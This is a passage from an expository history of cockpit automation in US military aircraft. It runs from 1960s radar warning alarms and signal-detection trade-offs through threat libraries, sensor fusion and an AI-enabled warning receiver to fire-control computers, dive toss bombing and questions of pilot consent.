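When a threat is present in 1% of intervals, (1 − p)/p is 99. If missing a missile is 20 times as bad as diving for nothing, the alarm should sound when L is greater than about 5. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should sound only when L is greater than 99.

A receiver's threshold implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the evidence in harmless and dangerous intervals follows two bell curves of equal width, as textbooks usually assume, a receiver with 95% detection and 5% false alarms has its threshold at L = 1. That setting is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The hurried designers of 1965 may never have calculated such a number, or even thought of one, but any fixed sensitivity implies some number of wasted dives that would be as bad as losing one aircraft.

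### The alarm and the crew as one detector

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) applied this theory to an alarm and a person working together. They had in mind factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor raises an alert and a person then examines the evidence and confirms or rejects it. They treated the monitor and the person as two stages of a single detector, with sources of information that are noisy and partly overlap.

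Designers usually set an alarm to perform best by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and the person together, and that their combined performance is very sensitive to how the person responds to alerts.

The invented receiver illustrates why. Threats are still present in 1% of intervals, and a miss is counted as 20 times as bad as a needless dive. The strict setting, with a threshold of about L = 5, detects 88% of threats and gives false alarms in 1.7% of harmless intervals. The lenient setting is the original one, which detects 95% of threats and gives false alarms in 5% of harmless intervals. The second look is again independent, with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate.

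| Arrangement | Threats missed | Needless dives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alarm alone | 12.3 | 163.8 | 410 |
| Lenient alarm alone | 5.0 | 495.0 | 595 |
| Strict alarm, then second look | 21.1 | 16.4 | 438 |
| Lenient alarm, then second look | 14.5 | 49.5 | 340 |

The strict alarm is better if the crew dives at every alert, but the lenient one is better if the back-seater checks each alert first, because he can reject false alarms but can do nothing about a threat that never set off the alarm. Having him check the strict alarm's alerts gives a slightly worse result than diving at every one.

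The lenient alarm also gives the back-seater 590 alerts to check instead of about 250. If the extra work tires him so much that he recognises only 70% of real threats, the penalty rises to about 720 and the lenient alarm loses its advantage. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommended considering the operator's workload when setting the alarm. By that standard, a receiver that crews felt driven to turn off was badly matched to them, however well it detected radars.

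People seem to use both an automatic judgement and their own evidence. O'Brien and Feldman asked volunteers to decide whether a system had failed, using four numerical gauges and an automated adviser whose accuracy varied. The results ruled out reliance on the gauges alone or the adviser alone, but could not settle whether people merged the two sources or just picked the better one. O'Brien and Feldman also describe an earlier experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which advice graded as "certain" or "possible" seemed to help somewhat more than a plain yes or no, which is all a launch light offered.

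### Whether the alarm took part in the decision

These calculations give the best reason to think that even a simple alarm plays a part in a decision. A crew deciding whether to dive has to weigh the danger of ignoring a real missile against the drawbacks of a needless break. The alarm's threshold already reflects that trade-off, because it sets how much evidence of a missile is enough to trigger a warning. If the evidence falls short, the crew gets no warning and doesn't know there was a decision to make.

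The argument becomes stronger if the crew has no time to check. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless dive, a second look does more harm than good, because the nine or ten extra missed threats outweigh the about 445 dives it prevents. So the crew should agree beforehand to dive at every alert. The threshold alone then determines which signals make them dive. Sorkin and Woods write that the automated monitor makes "preprogrammed decisions" about the state of the system it watches.

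The designer chose the receiver's threshold and could give reasons for making it strict or lenient. The circuit only compared a voltage with that fixed level to detect whether a signal was present. It did not determine what to do about the signal, and it could not object if the pilot ignored the light.

This reply is right that the receiver did not choose its alert threshold. But if the threshold was a choice, an engineer in California made it months before take-off, which undermines the crew's claim to have decided alone. The engineer had never seen the flight and had to choose one compromise setting for both the quiet approach and the defences of Hanoi. Like someone who writes a standing order, the engineer shaped many decisions in advance without weighing any of them individually.

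Crews were also free to turn down the receiver's volume, blank a band or switch the set off. If they disagreed with the way the alarm worked, they could complain to a company representative. *The Radar Warning Story* claims that when a new requirement came up at Da Nang, the representative sometimes changed the installed equipment within 72 hours.

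## Ranking: when the warning receiver became a computer

The analogue receivers of 1965 drew a line for almost every radar they detected, and the crew had to work out which lines mattered. This was manageable when there were few missile radars. By 1969 the Soviet Union was fielding deadlier missiles and anti-aircraft guns, and the US Navy, worried mainly about the Mediterranean, started work on a new generation of receivers. According to *The Radar Warning Story*, Applied Technology's engineers had wanted as much signal data as possible, but now they had to discard data on anything that was not lethal.

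The company was promoting its newer sets, but arithmetic supports its account. Thirty radars each sending 1,000 pulses a second produce 30,000 pulses a second, or one every 33 microseconds on average. An APR-25 in range of all of them would have drawn up to thirty lines on one small screen and played thirty tones at once. Most of that had to be left out, and the crew had no time to do it.

### From circuits to software

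The AN/ALR-45, which reached the US Navy's fleet between 1970 and 1974, processed signals with digital logic, but its makers still thought of improving it by adding a circuit board. In 1972 Applied Technology's managers concluded that, with a fast enough processor, they could achieve the same result by changing the contents of a cheap memory. The company had begun to change from an analogue circuit designer into a computer firm in 1971, largely to save money.

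The US Air Force's AN/ALR-46 was the first software-controlled warning receiver in service. Applied Technology, later part of Litton, and Dalmo-Victor both built it, though *The Radar Warning Story* leaves Dalmo-Victor out of its account of the set. Dalmo-Victor's engineers and Air Force engineers from Warner Robins in Georgia installed the ALR-46 in F-105G missile-hunting aircraft for its first operational trials in August 1972. By January 1973 it was reliable enough for the Air Force to send it to Southeast Asia, and Phantoms later carried it too.

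In July 1973 Applied Technology completed what it calls the first computer designed specifically for electronic warfare. By the company's figures, the computer took up about 1.5 litres, used 45 watts and could move 1.25 million words of data a second. The company had wanted a machine that could separate overlapping radar signals and that a squadron could reprogram beside the aircraft.

### Separating the pulses

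A receiver in range of several radars picks up all their pulses in one stream. Before it can identify any radar, it has to sort the pulses by source, a step engineers call deinterleaving.

Suppose one radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds and another sends one every 700. Over 3,000 microseconds, pulses might arrive at 0, 100, 800, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,200, 2,900 and 3,000. The gaps between neighbouring pulses are 100, 700, 200, 500, 500, 200, 700 and 100. The first radar's interval of 1,000 is not among them. A circuit that only counted pulses would report about 2,430 a second, which matches neither radar.

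A computer can store the arrival times and test possible intervals against them. If it starts at 100 and looks for a pulse every 700 microseconds, it finds pulses at 800, 1,500, 2,200 and 2,900. It removes these and the first pulse from the list, and the four that remain are exactly 1,000 microseconds apart. With thirty radars, many patterns fit by chance, so receivers also group pulses by frequency and direction before they look for regular intervals.

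### The threat library

Once the computer has separated a train of pulses, it compares their frequency, interval and width with a stored table of known radars, called the threat library (or, in the US Navy, the mission data file). One measurement is seldom enough to identify a radar. Its frequency may fit three entries in the library, while its pulse interval fits only one of those three, along with two others. Applied Technology's engineers therefore used frequency and interval as a pair, and expressed the match as the conditional probability of each type of radar given that pair.

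An example with invented numbers shows how much uncertainty a match can leave. Of 1,000 emitters, 100 are hostile and 900 are friendly. A certain pattern comes from 60% of the hostile emitters and 5% of the friendly ones, or 60 hostile and 45 friendly emitters. The probability that an emitter with this pattern is hostile is therefore 60/105, or about 57%.

As with the launch light, the answer depends on what share of the emitters are hostile. It is 89% when 40% are hostile and 20% when 2% are.

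A pilot would not have seen any of these percentages. The ALR-46 displayed each emitter as a single symbol from a small set. Heatblur's *Radar warning receiver*, part of the manual for a flight simulation of the F-4E rather than an official document, lists one symbol for a group of fighters that includes the American F-15 and F-16 and the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27. A crew could not tell from such a symbol whether the fighter was friendly. The symbol nonetheless looked like an answer, unlike the old strobe, which had looked like raw evidence for the crew to interpret.

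The ambiguity got worse as radars improved. Sticht, Mulham and Johnson (1997), three US Navy engineers writing in *Situational Awareness in the Tactical Air Environment*, explain that newer fighter radars used nearly identical frequencies and very similar pulse intervals. They also changed both while operating, so a radar could switch from a pattern that identified it to one that many radars shared. One remedy was to define each pulse interval in the library more narrowly. This separated similar radars but raised the risk of missing one whose timing had drifted outside its entry.

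The Navy's AN/ALR-67, which Applied Technology won the contract to develop in 1975, had the same problem in its second version. A third version, nearing completion in 1997, measured each pulse more precisely and had separate symbols for hostile, ambiguous, friendly and unknown emitters. The pilot could also call up the measured frequency and pulse interval behind a symbol. The fleet's receivers had taken about a quarter of a century to come close to showing pilots when an identification was uncertain.

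### What the crew did not see

After identifying the radars, the computer had to rank them by danger. Heatblur's manual describes how the ALR-46 did this in the Phantom. The receiver normally showed up to 16 emitters, but in a crowded sky the crew could press a button to show only the five most dangerous. The computer estimated danger from each emitter's distance and operating mode and from the threat library. It placed more dangerous emitters nearer the centre of the screen and drew a diamond around the one it ranked highest.

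The distance was itself an estimate because, as Sticht and colleagues point out, warning receivers cannot measure range. The simulated ALR-46 calculates it by comparing the signal's strength with the radar's known power, so misidentifying the radar would also produce a wrong distance, and then a wrong place in the order.

In another invented example of such an ordering, the library assigns each type of radar a lethality from 1 to 10. The computer multiplies this by one factor for nearness and another for mode. The mode factor is 1 for a radar that is tracking and 0.5 for one that is only searching.

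| Emitter | Lethality | Nearness | Mode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun radar, tracking | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Distant missile radar, tracking | 9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Nearer missile radar, searching | 9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.15 |
| Fighter radar, searching | 7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

If the screen has room for three, the crew sees the gun and both missile radars. If the person who wrote the library had given the fighter a lethality of 8 instead of 7, its score would be 3.2 and it would replace the nearer missile radar on the screen, even though the situation outside the aircraft would be the same.

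The ALR-46 left out long-range search radars and emitters that were not in its library unless the crew asked for them. It also gave short-range guns and missiles lower priority when the aircraft was too high for them to reach. Diving at a target could bring the aircraft within their range, so the pilot had to remember to switch this rule off by pressing a button marked LOW ALT.

The crew could also choose between stored libraries, one for land threats and one for sea threats. The manual warns that the tracking radar of a Soviet-designed frigate appears as a 4 with the sea library loaded and as an 8 with the land library. A pilot who had selected the wrong library would see the wrong symbol, displayed clearly and steadily.

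The computer solved a problem that crews had in 1972–73, when the launch light gave no direction. When the simulated ALR-46 detects missile guidance commands, it circles the radar it has matched them to, which gives the crew a bearing as well as a warning. But the bearing depends on that match, and if the computer circles the wrong radar, the crew may turn away from the wrong missile site. The analogue set had only indicated that a signal was present.

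### The specialist in the F-4G

In the F-4G Wild Weasel, the ranking influenced what the crew attacked. The US Air Force converted F-4Es into F-4Gs in the second half of the 1970s to hunt missile sites, replacing the nose gun with a new receiving system, the AN/APR-38. The electronic warfare officer in the back seat, a specialist in enemy radars, needed to know a radar's location as well as its direction so that he could attack it with a missile.

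A receiver can find the distance to a radar without transmitting by taking bearings on it from two places. Suppose an aircraft passes a radar 20 nautical miles directly off its wing, flies straight on for four miles and takes a second bearing. The bearing will have shifted by about 11 degrees, and the two lines cross at the radar. If the measured shift is wrong by up to one degree, the calculated distance will be between 18 and 22 miles. With an error of up to five degrees, the accuracy David Gledhill gives for the later British warning set, it could be anywhere between 14 and 36. The F-4G therefore needed much more precise antennas than an ordinary fighter, and a computer to keep updating the calculations for many radars at once.

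The APR-38's computer identified, located and ranked each emitter, and marked the most dangerous one on the officer's display. He could overrule the ranking. If he thought another radar mattered more, perhaps because the bombers behind him would pass closer to it, he designated that one and the system treated it as the target. The ALR-46, as Heatblur's manual describes it, has a simpler form of the same control. The crew hold down a button to step the diamond from one symbol to the next. When they let go of the button, the diamond stays on that symbol until the signal disappears or they release the diamond.

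He had much less control over the earlier steps. To reject an identification, he needed some other evidence of what the radar was, and he could not designate a radar that the computer had merged with its neighbour. His training helped, since a specialist with time to study a signal might notice an error, but a pilot alone in a fighter would usually have neither the time nor the training.

The F-4G comes closer than the launch light to meeting the conditions for a shared decision. One condition is that both parties compare at least two courses of action. When a crew is trying to escape, a warning receiver that ranks radars is comparing dangers, and the crew still has to compare turning with diving. But when an F-4G crew was choosing what to attack, each radar on the list was a possible target, so the computer was comparing courses of action.

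The computer did not share the officer's decision. When he moved the mark, it aimed the weapon at the new target, and it had no way to raise an objection that might make him reconsider. But this shows only that he had full authority over the options he could see. Somebody else could still have decided which options appeared on the screen.

### The people who wrote the library

A programmer on the ground had decided before take-off that a missile radar deserves a 9 and a fighter a 7, and the computer only multiplied the numbers. Someone on the ground had likewise chosen the analogue receiver's alert threshold before take-off.

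The AN/ALR-69 entered service in the mid-1970s and later equipped many F-16s. By the early 1990s its memory was full, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *AN/ALR-69 Radar Warning Receiver*. Programmers could then add a new radar only by removing something else. The Air Force replaced 12K of working memory with 128K, and 40K of reprogrammable storage with 256K. Programmers normally made 20 to 30 software changes at a time, but on this occasion they made more than 120, including the latest threat data.

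Portugal had to wait for its warning receiver software because it depended on American programmers. It bought 20 F-16s, and early in 1995 it asked for the improved receiver in them. The engineers at Warner Robins could not release the export software until the US Air Force had settled its own version, which had faults in testing, so the first shipments came in US fiscal year 1997. Late that fiscal year, Portugal accepted an interim package that was for training only and contained "most of the requested emitters."

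A Portuguese pilot flying with that package could ignore any symbol on the screen, but the screen showed him only the radars that the engineers in Georgia had included. FAS does not report which emitters were left out or why, and air forces keep the contents of their libraries secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the omissions mattered.

Programmers have since become much faster. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test* describes a test in which engineers updated a jamming pod's software overnight to improve on each day's results. Faster updates allow mistakes in the library to be corrected sooner, but a pilot may also fly on Tuesday with a different ordering from Monday's and not know what has changed.

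Designers also began using the ranking to direct jamming. Aircraft had limited jamming power and faced many radars, so the receiver passed its ordered list to the jammer, which concentrated its power on the radars at the top. In aircraft that worked this way, the pilot had less protection from a radar with a low score, as well as no symbol for it on the display.

### One picture from several sensors

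In the early 1990s the US Navy investigated how its tactical aircraft coped with enemy radars and missiles. It found that separate pieces of equipment overworked the aircrews, who responded to threats at the wrong time and wasted their limited supply of decoys. The Navy turned to sensor fusion, which combines the reports of several sensors into one track or picture.

Sticht and colleagues describe a display of this kind under development for the F/A-18E/F fighter in 1997. It showed up to ten tracks, each combining what the radar, the warning receiver and other sources had reported about one object. Friendly tracks were green, nonlethal ones yellow, lethal ones red and critical ones flashing red. The five most important threats had rings sized to the weapon's range. The computer ranked these threats by lethality and by how far the aircraft had already flown into the ring.

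The rings also showed whether the information came from a briefing before the flight, the warning receiver alone, or several sensors together. This matters because two sources can share an error, as the strobe and the launch light could. For example, if a second aircraft's receiver also reports the radar pattern that meant a hostile emitter 57% of the time, software that treats the two reports as independent will raise the probability to 94%. But if both receivers detected the same friendly radar and matched it against the same library, the second report repeats the first one's error, and the correct figure is still 57%.

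On 12 March 1997, 14 aircrew flew a simulated cockpit with the new displays and filled in a questionnaire. They liked the displays, but their opinions do not show whether they made better choices. Valerie Gawron warned in the same proceedings that fusion and decision aids had not always improved pilots' awareness or their results as designers expected.

In *Cognitively-Engineered Multisensor Data Fusion Systems for Military Applications*, Muller (2006) showed fighter pilots images that combined ordinary and infrared pictures during a simulated combat mission, and measured how quickly and accurately they identified targets. She concluded that the method showed promise, but she accepted a 10% risk of a false positive, where most researchers accept 5%, so the result is encouraging but not strong. She also complained that most work on fusion aimed to recognise targets automatically and treated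 the human user as "little more than an afterthought".

Muller reproduces a scheme that divides fusion into levels. Software can combine the raw data from each sensor, features extracted from that data, or the identifications each sensor has already made. Combining early lets a faint trace in one sensor support a faint trace in another, but it is easier for a person to ask which sensor was wrong when their identifications stay separate for longer.

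The F-22 and F-35, single-seat American stealth fighters that entered service in 2005 and 2015, made sensor fusion standard. Their software merges data from the aircraft's own radar, its passive receivers and other aircraft into common tracks, and the F-35 adds infrared cameras around the airframe. The pilot of a 1966 Phantom could compare a strobe with what his back-seater had seen out of the window, and he knew which information came from which source. An F-35 pilot gets a track for which the software has usually made that comparison already. No one person could do this as fast, but the pilot has less information with which to check the result.

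### Learning to rank

In December 2024 Raytheon flew an F-16 near Tucson, Arizona, with a warning receiver that used machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of from a programmer's table. Raytheon's parent company, RTX (2025), announced the result the following February and called the receiver the first of its kind for a fourth-generation aircraft, meaning the F-16 and others of its era. The system, called the Containerized Algorithm Deployment System (CADS), adds a graphics processor to an existing receiver. "Containerized" means that each algorithm is a self-contained package, so engineers can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Raytheon, the Georgia Tech Research Institute and a company called Vadum supplied the algorithms for the tests.

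CADS does the familiar job of ranking signals. DefenseScoop's *Raytheon ready to add AI-enabled radar warning receiver to fighter jets* (2025) quotes Michael Baladjanian, a Raytheon vice-president, as saying that a crew might get "flooded with 100 different looks" and that the system would help by telling them which signal was more important. Raytheon designed CADS for the ALR-69A, a digital descendant of the receiver whose memory had filled up. CADS works alongside the mission data file without replacing it.

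CADS may be new in how it handles radars that are not in the library. An ALR-46 could only label such a radar unknown. Baladjanian claimed that CADS could analyse unknown signals more accurately, and the trade publication FlightGlobal adds that machine learning makes receivers harder to deceive. The War Zone's *AI-Enabled Cognitive Electronic Warfare Capability Plugs Into F-16's Existing Radar Warning Receiver* (2025) describes CADS as the beginning of systems that adapt on their own to threats outside the library. Raytheon had promised this earlier, when it won a contract for at least 779 ALR-69A sets. Evertiq's *US Air Force selects Raytheon's all digital radar warning receiver* quotes a company executive's plan to add modules so that the receiver could "autonomously adapt to new threats." The 2025 announcement claims only that CADS can sense, identify and prioritize threats, not that it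 rewrites its own rules in flight.

Machine learning makes it harder to say whose judgement the ranking reflects. With a library, an investigator can find the entry that gave a fighter a 7 and ask the person who wrote it. A trained model has no such entry. Its ranking comes from engineers' judgements about which examples to use, how to label them and which errors the training program should avoid, none of which were made about a particular radar.

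The choice of training examples can cause the same error in a model that a wrong guess about the surroundings causes in a library. Suppose engineers train a model on a collection in which half the emitters are hostile, because they most want it to learn those. For the pattern in the earlier example, the model will report a 92% chance of a hostile radar. Where only 10% of emitters are hostile, the right figure is 57%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the true proportion, but before a war they have to guess it.

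Raytheon had carried out six laboratory tests and five flight tests by February 2025, according to DefenseScoop. It was not obvious who would buy the system. BAE Systems was already supplying a different receiver for US Air Force F-16s, according to Calibre Defence's *Raytheon demonstrates AI-enabled radar warning receiver*. In March 2026, Deepwave, which makes the processor and some of the software, announced that it had delivered the first low-rate production units and that the Air National Guard had deployed CADS on its F-16s (Deepwave, 2026).

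Both announcements come from companies that sell the equipment, and no independent test of CADS appears to be public. Neither company gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of radar types in the trials. Neither explains which symbol the pilot sees when the trained model and the library identify the same radar differently.

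## Calculation with consent: firing solutions and automatic bomb release

A warning receiver left the crew to act on what it showed them, but the Phantom's weapons computers could also act on their own calculations. One calculated when a missile could reach its target and could block a launch outside those limits. Another calculated when to release a bomb and then released it. Neither weapon would leave the aircraft until the pilot consented by pulling a trigger or pressing a button.

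### The dot and the circle

In the F-4E, a computer processed the radar's measurements of a target and displayed the results on the radar screen. Heatblur's *Air to Air Radar Operation*, from the same flight-simulation manual that describes the ALR-46, explains the symbols. An official source, Naval Air Systems Command's *NATOPS Flight Manual Navy Model F-4J Aircraft* (1975), lists some of the same terms.

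The back-seater used a hand control to move a marker over the target's echo. He half-squeezed the control's trigger to point the antenna along that bearing, then squeezed it fully to lock on. The computer then drew a dot, a circle and two range marks.

The aim dot showed the pilot where to steer, and he turned the aircraft to bring the dot towards the centre. At long range, following the dot put him on a collision course, the quickest way to reach the target. Once he was within the missile's maximum range, following it pointed the aircraft somewhat ahead of the target, so that the missile would have to turn less after launch.

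The circle showed the allowable steering error, which is how far the pilot could be from the ideal heading and still have a good chance of a hit. It widened after the target came within maximum range and shrank as the target approached minimum range. For the AIM-7E Sparrow, the maximum allowable error was 25 degrees.

Both range marks for a Sparrow showed a maximum range, but on different assumptions. One assumed that the target would hold its course and the other that it would turn away as tightly as possible. Suppose a missile averages 700 metres a second and can guide for 20 seconds, so it travels 14 kilometres. A target flying towards it at 300 metres a second covers 6 kilometres in that time, and the pilot can fire from 20 kilometres away. If the target instead turns round instantly and flees at the same speed, the missile has to make up those 6 kilometres, and the pilot must fire from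 within 8. (A real turn takes several seconds, which makes the second figure somewhat larger.)

A pilot 12 kilometres from this target was between the two marks. His missile would hit if the enemy flew on and miss if the enemy turned away at once. The computer could calculate both limits, but it had no information about whether the enemy had seen him. The pilot had to guess, then decide whether to fire or get closer first.

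When the dot was inside the circle and the target was in range, "shoot" lights came on, but the pilot still had to pull the trigger. If the target got too close, an X appeared and the circle vanished.

Futrell, Greenhalgh and colleagues (1976) report in *Aces and Aerial Victories* that the US Air Force originally split the credit for a victory between the two crewmen. In 1972 it changed the rule to give each man full credit, backdated to April 1965. This doubled the back-seater's official share, although his work had not changed.

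### A computer that could block the shot

When a switch was set to IN, the computer blocked the pilot from firing a Sparrow unless the target was in range and the dot was inside the circle. When the switch was set to OUT, the crew could fire at any time, according to Heatblur's *Multiple Weapons System*. The computer also lifted the block automatically when the target was jamming the radar, since jamming prevented the radar from measuring range normally.

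With the switch at IN, a launch therefore needed both the pilot and the computer. If the pilot pulled the trigger too early, the missile stayed on the aircraft. This makes it more plausible to say that the computer shared in the decision than that the launch light did.

The computer still only checked an angle and a distance against limits. It did not compare the shot with a better one ten seconds later or with leaving the target alone. The crew also decided whether the computer could block a shot, and could turn that function off with a switch. This was a cautious form of delegation, because the computer could only hold a missile back.

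In a close fight, the radar could also select the target. The pilot pressed one button to put the radar into a short-range mode and another to start an automatic search of a tall strip of sky about 15 degrees wide. The radar locked on to a suitable target it found there. If the crew did not want that target, they pressed the second button again to resume the search.

Normally the back-seater chose a target and the radar followed it, but with an automatic lock the radar selected the target and the crew accepted or rejected it. "Suitable" meant only that the radar could track the target, so an American aircraft in the strip could be suitable. When the pilot pulled the trigger after an automatic lock, he was confirming the choice of target as well as the timing, and he needed some other way to know whose aircraft it was.

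### Dive toss

In ordinary dive bombing, the pilot chose the moment of release. The US Air Force's delivery manual for non-nuclear weapons, *T.O. 1F-4C-34-1-1*, refers him to tables of sight settings for the planned dive. He set the sight, flew the dive and pressed the bomb button when the aiming mark was on the target. The setting was right for only one combination of angle, speed and height, so a pilot who was too steep, slow or high at release would miss.

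The F-4D, in production from 1966, and the later F-4E had a release computer that removed much of this difficulty. Anderegg describes its most useful mode, dive toss.

Before the attack, the back-seater entered a number for the bomb's air resistance. The pilot rolled into a dive and put his gunsight on the target. The back-seater then locked the radar on to the ground at that point, which gave the computer the straight-line distance to the target. The navigation equipment supplied its other inputs, the aircraft's height and dive angle. Once the radar was tracking steadily, the pilot pressed the bomb button and held it while he pulled out of the dive. The computer released the bomb when it calculated that the bomb would hit.

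A simplified example shows why the moment of release matters so much. Suppose the aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, and the radar measures 3,000 metres to the target. The aircraft is then 1,500 metres up and about 2,600 metres from the target along the ground. Ignoring air resistance and wind, a bomb released at height h with downward speed w and forward speed u falls for a time t, given by

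h = wt + ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In that time it travels a distance ut along the ground. The computer has to release the bomb when ut equals the remaining distance to the target.

If the pilot pulls out at about 4g, the nose rises by roughly 7 degrees a second. This makes the bomb travel farther while the aircraft gets closer to the target.

| Seconds after pull-out begins | Nose below horizon | Distance to target (m) | Distance bomb would travel (m) | Result |
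|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30° | 2,598 | 1,926 | About 670 m short |
| 1.0 | 23° | 2,374 | 2,208 | About 170 m short |
| 1.3 | 21° | 2,305 | 2,308 | Almost exact |
| 1.4 | 20° | 2,281 | 2,344 | About 60 m long |

An error of a tenth of a second in the release moves the bomb by about 60 metres, more than enough to miss a truck. No pilot could time a release that finely by feel while pulling 4g, so the computer contributed a great deal to the result.

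The pilot has already decided what counts as a good result, and the computer solves an equation to find the one instant of release that achieves it. In a narrow sense the computer can be said to compare many courses of action, much as a satellite navigator compares routes, since at each instant it either releases the bomb or waits. But it has no way to hold back the bomb on the grounds that the target is a school or the dive is too dangerous. If the pilot lets go of the button before the release, the bomb stays on the aircraft.

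### Why crews distrusted it

Anderegg writes that when everything worked perfectly, dive toss was more accurate than the average pilot bombing manually. Often it did not work perfectly, and in the worst cases the bomb fell as soon as the pilot pressed the button, or very late as he climbed away. Both errors embarrassed the crews and sometimes endangered friendly troops.

In the example above, a bomb released at the first press would land about 670 metres short. Small errors mattered too. If the radar overestimated the distance by 100 metres and everything else was right, the computer would place the target about 87 metres too far away along the ground, and the bomb would overshoot by about the same distance.

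Back-seaters found that each aircraft had its own errors, and squadron weapons offices kept track of them. If an aircraft always missed in the same way, entering a false figure for the bomb's air resistance could often correct the error. This changed the computer's calculation so that the bomb landed closer to the target.

Some of the resistance came from training and squadron culture more than from concerns about accuracy. Instructors taught fighter pilots to rely on themselves, and in many squadrons the older men laughed at anyone who let the computer drop his bombs, even where official policy favoured it. Crews who distrusted the system didn't use it, and it deteriorated from lack of use, which gave them more reason to distrust it. Well into the 1970s, pilots published detailed articles on manual bombing that ignored the computer.

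F-4E crews at Korat in Thailand used dive toss almost exclusively over Laos and Vietnam, with excellent results by Anderegg's account. His history relies heavily on interviews, and he warns that memories fade, so his account is not a precise measure of their accuracy. But if the Korat crews did well with the same type of equipment, faulty hardware alone cannot explain why other squadrons rejected dive toss. Maintenance, practice and pride probably all mattered.

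In the autumn of 1974 Captain John Jumper, a student at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School, tried to extend the computer's use to throwing bombs from several miles away, so that crews would not have to fly over a defended target. Some instructors ridiculed the idea because a bomb thrown that far might miss by hundreds of feet. Jumper's solution was to drop several bombs at once.

He led four Phantoms in at low level behind a mountain. At six and a half miles they climbed to 3,000 feet and pointed at a mock airfield. Each back-seater locked on to the ground, and each aircraft tossed four practice bombs from nearly five miles away. Three of the four strings crossed the target, and the fourth fell well short. The crews had turned away so quickly that none saw the bombs land.

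No one used the method in combat, and one exercise with four aircraft is not much evidence of its accuracy. But the exercise does show that pilots could give the computer a larger part in an attack while making a more deliberate decision themselves. Jumper knew about the system's errors, had consulted the company that built it, and chose a method that allowed for those errors.

### The F-14's firing order

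The Grumman F-14 Tomcat, which replaced the Phantom as the US Navy's fleet defender, had to deal with many bombers at once. Its AWG-9 weapons system could track up to 24 targets and guide missiles to six of them simultaneously. To do this, the radar kept scanning and updated each target's track every time the beam passed, whereas the Phantom's radar had to lock on to one target.

According to The Aviationist's *How the F-14 Tomcat was Top Dog* (2026), the AWG-9's computer calculated firing priorities for hostile aircraft and showed them on the back-seater's display, along with each target's altitude, heading and identity. He could override the priorities manually. According to Heatblur's simulation manual for the F-14, which describes the same automatic numbering, the pilot pressed the trigger once to launch at target number one. Its number disappeared, the other targets moved up by one,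 and he waited for the missile to get clear before pressing again.

The computer therefore set the order automatically, but it did not fire the whole sequence on one command. The back-seater could also choose an automatic or manual form of the multiple-target mode, or lock on to a single target, as Heatblur's *Radar Interface* explains. He set the expected size of the targets, which the computer used to calculate when a missile could reach them. A wrong setting would produce a wrong result, as a wrong air-resistance figure would in a Phantom.

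The Aviationist does not give the rule the computer used to rank targets, and a different rule could change the order. Suppose two bombers are approaching a carrier, one 60 nautical miles away at 8 miles a minute and the other 80 miles away at 16 miles a minute. Ranking by distance puts the first bomber at the top, but ranking by arrival time puts the second there, because it will arrive in five minutes and the first in seven and a half. If there are eight bombers and six missiles, the rule also determines which two the crew do not attack.

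Like the F-4G's computer, the AWG-9 compared courses of action, but the crew could overrule its order of targets. If the back-seater left that order unchanged, perhaps because he had a dozen tracks to watch, it became the crew's order without either man having considered it.

A second filter, a button on the display, hid tracks that the system classed as non-attackable and so limited what he could reconsider. He controlled this filter, unlike the library that determined what an ALR-46 could recognise, so he at least knew that he had hidden something.

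### When consent is real

A pilot who presses a button has formally consented, but whether he has made a real choice depends on what he knew, how long he had, and whether he could in practice have refused.

A dive-toss pilot knew his target and his bomb, but he could not check the computer's answer. In the example above, he had 1.3 seconds between pressing the button and the release, while pulling out of a steep dive. Heatblur's *Weapon Release Computer Set (WRCS)* describes a tone that sounded from the button press until the first bomb left the aircraft. The tone reminded the pilot that he was still permitting the release, but gave him no reason to stop it. Pilots used the tone mainly in training because it could drown out other sounds.

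His real decision therefore came before he pressed the button, when he chose dive toss over manual bombing. The squadron's records of each aircraft's errors helped him make that choice. If he knew that this computer dropped its bombs slightly long and that his back-seater had corrected for it, he could judge whether to trust it. Otherwise, he was consenting to the computer's release without knowing how accurate it was likely to be.

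The Navy dealt with the problem of knowledge partly by making crews responsible for knowing all 544 pages of Naval Air Systems Command's F-4J manual. The manual also warns that it is "not a substitute for sound judgement". Making crews responsible in this way makes it easier to hold a pilot answerable for what he consented to, but it can't ensure that he understood it.

Pilots could realistically refuse to use the computer, and many squadrons refused dive toss for years. Every pilot had practised manual bombing, which worked, and his colleagues were more likely to mock him for using the computer than for ignoring it. But if he let go of the button during an attack, he had flown into the defences for nothing and would have to come round again to bomb the target.

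Pilots used the same button to release a bomb immediately in manual bombing and, in dive toss, to let the computer release it at the moment it calculated. When a faulty computer released the bomb at the first press, the pilot had consented to a release, but not at that moment. Nuclear weapons had a separate control for consent, labeled "Nuclear Store Consent Switch" in a drawing in the Air Force's delivery manual.

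The F-14's crew usually had more time. If a bomber was 60 nautical miles away and the two aircraft were closing at 20 miles a minute, the crew had three minutes before they met, which was long enough to question the firing order. The pilot also had to press the trigger separately for each missile, which gave him up to six chances to stop. But the crew could not see a bomber at 60 miles, so nearly everything they knew about it came from the system whose firing order they were approving, or from other people by radio.

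### Knowing whose aircraft it was

The Phantom's shoot lights depended on distance and direction, so they would come on for an American aircraft as well as for a MiG. In Vietnam, this led to limits on when crews could fire.

The National Interest's *The Air Force Was Unprepared to Dogfight in Vietnam* (2024) states that the rules of engagement required crews to identify a target visually before firing, although a Sparrow could reach an approaching fighter 12 miles away. At that distance the 25-foot wingspan of a MiG-21 spans about 1.4 minutes of arc, close to the limit of normal eyesight, so a crew could see a speck at best. By the time they could recognise the aircraft, they had lost most of the missile's range advantage.

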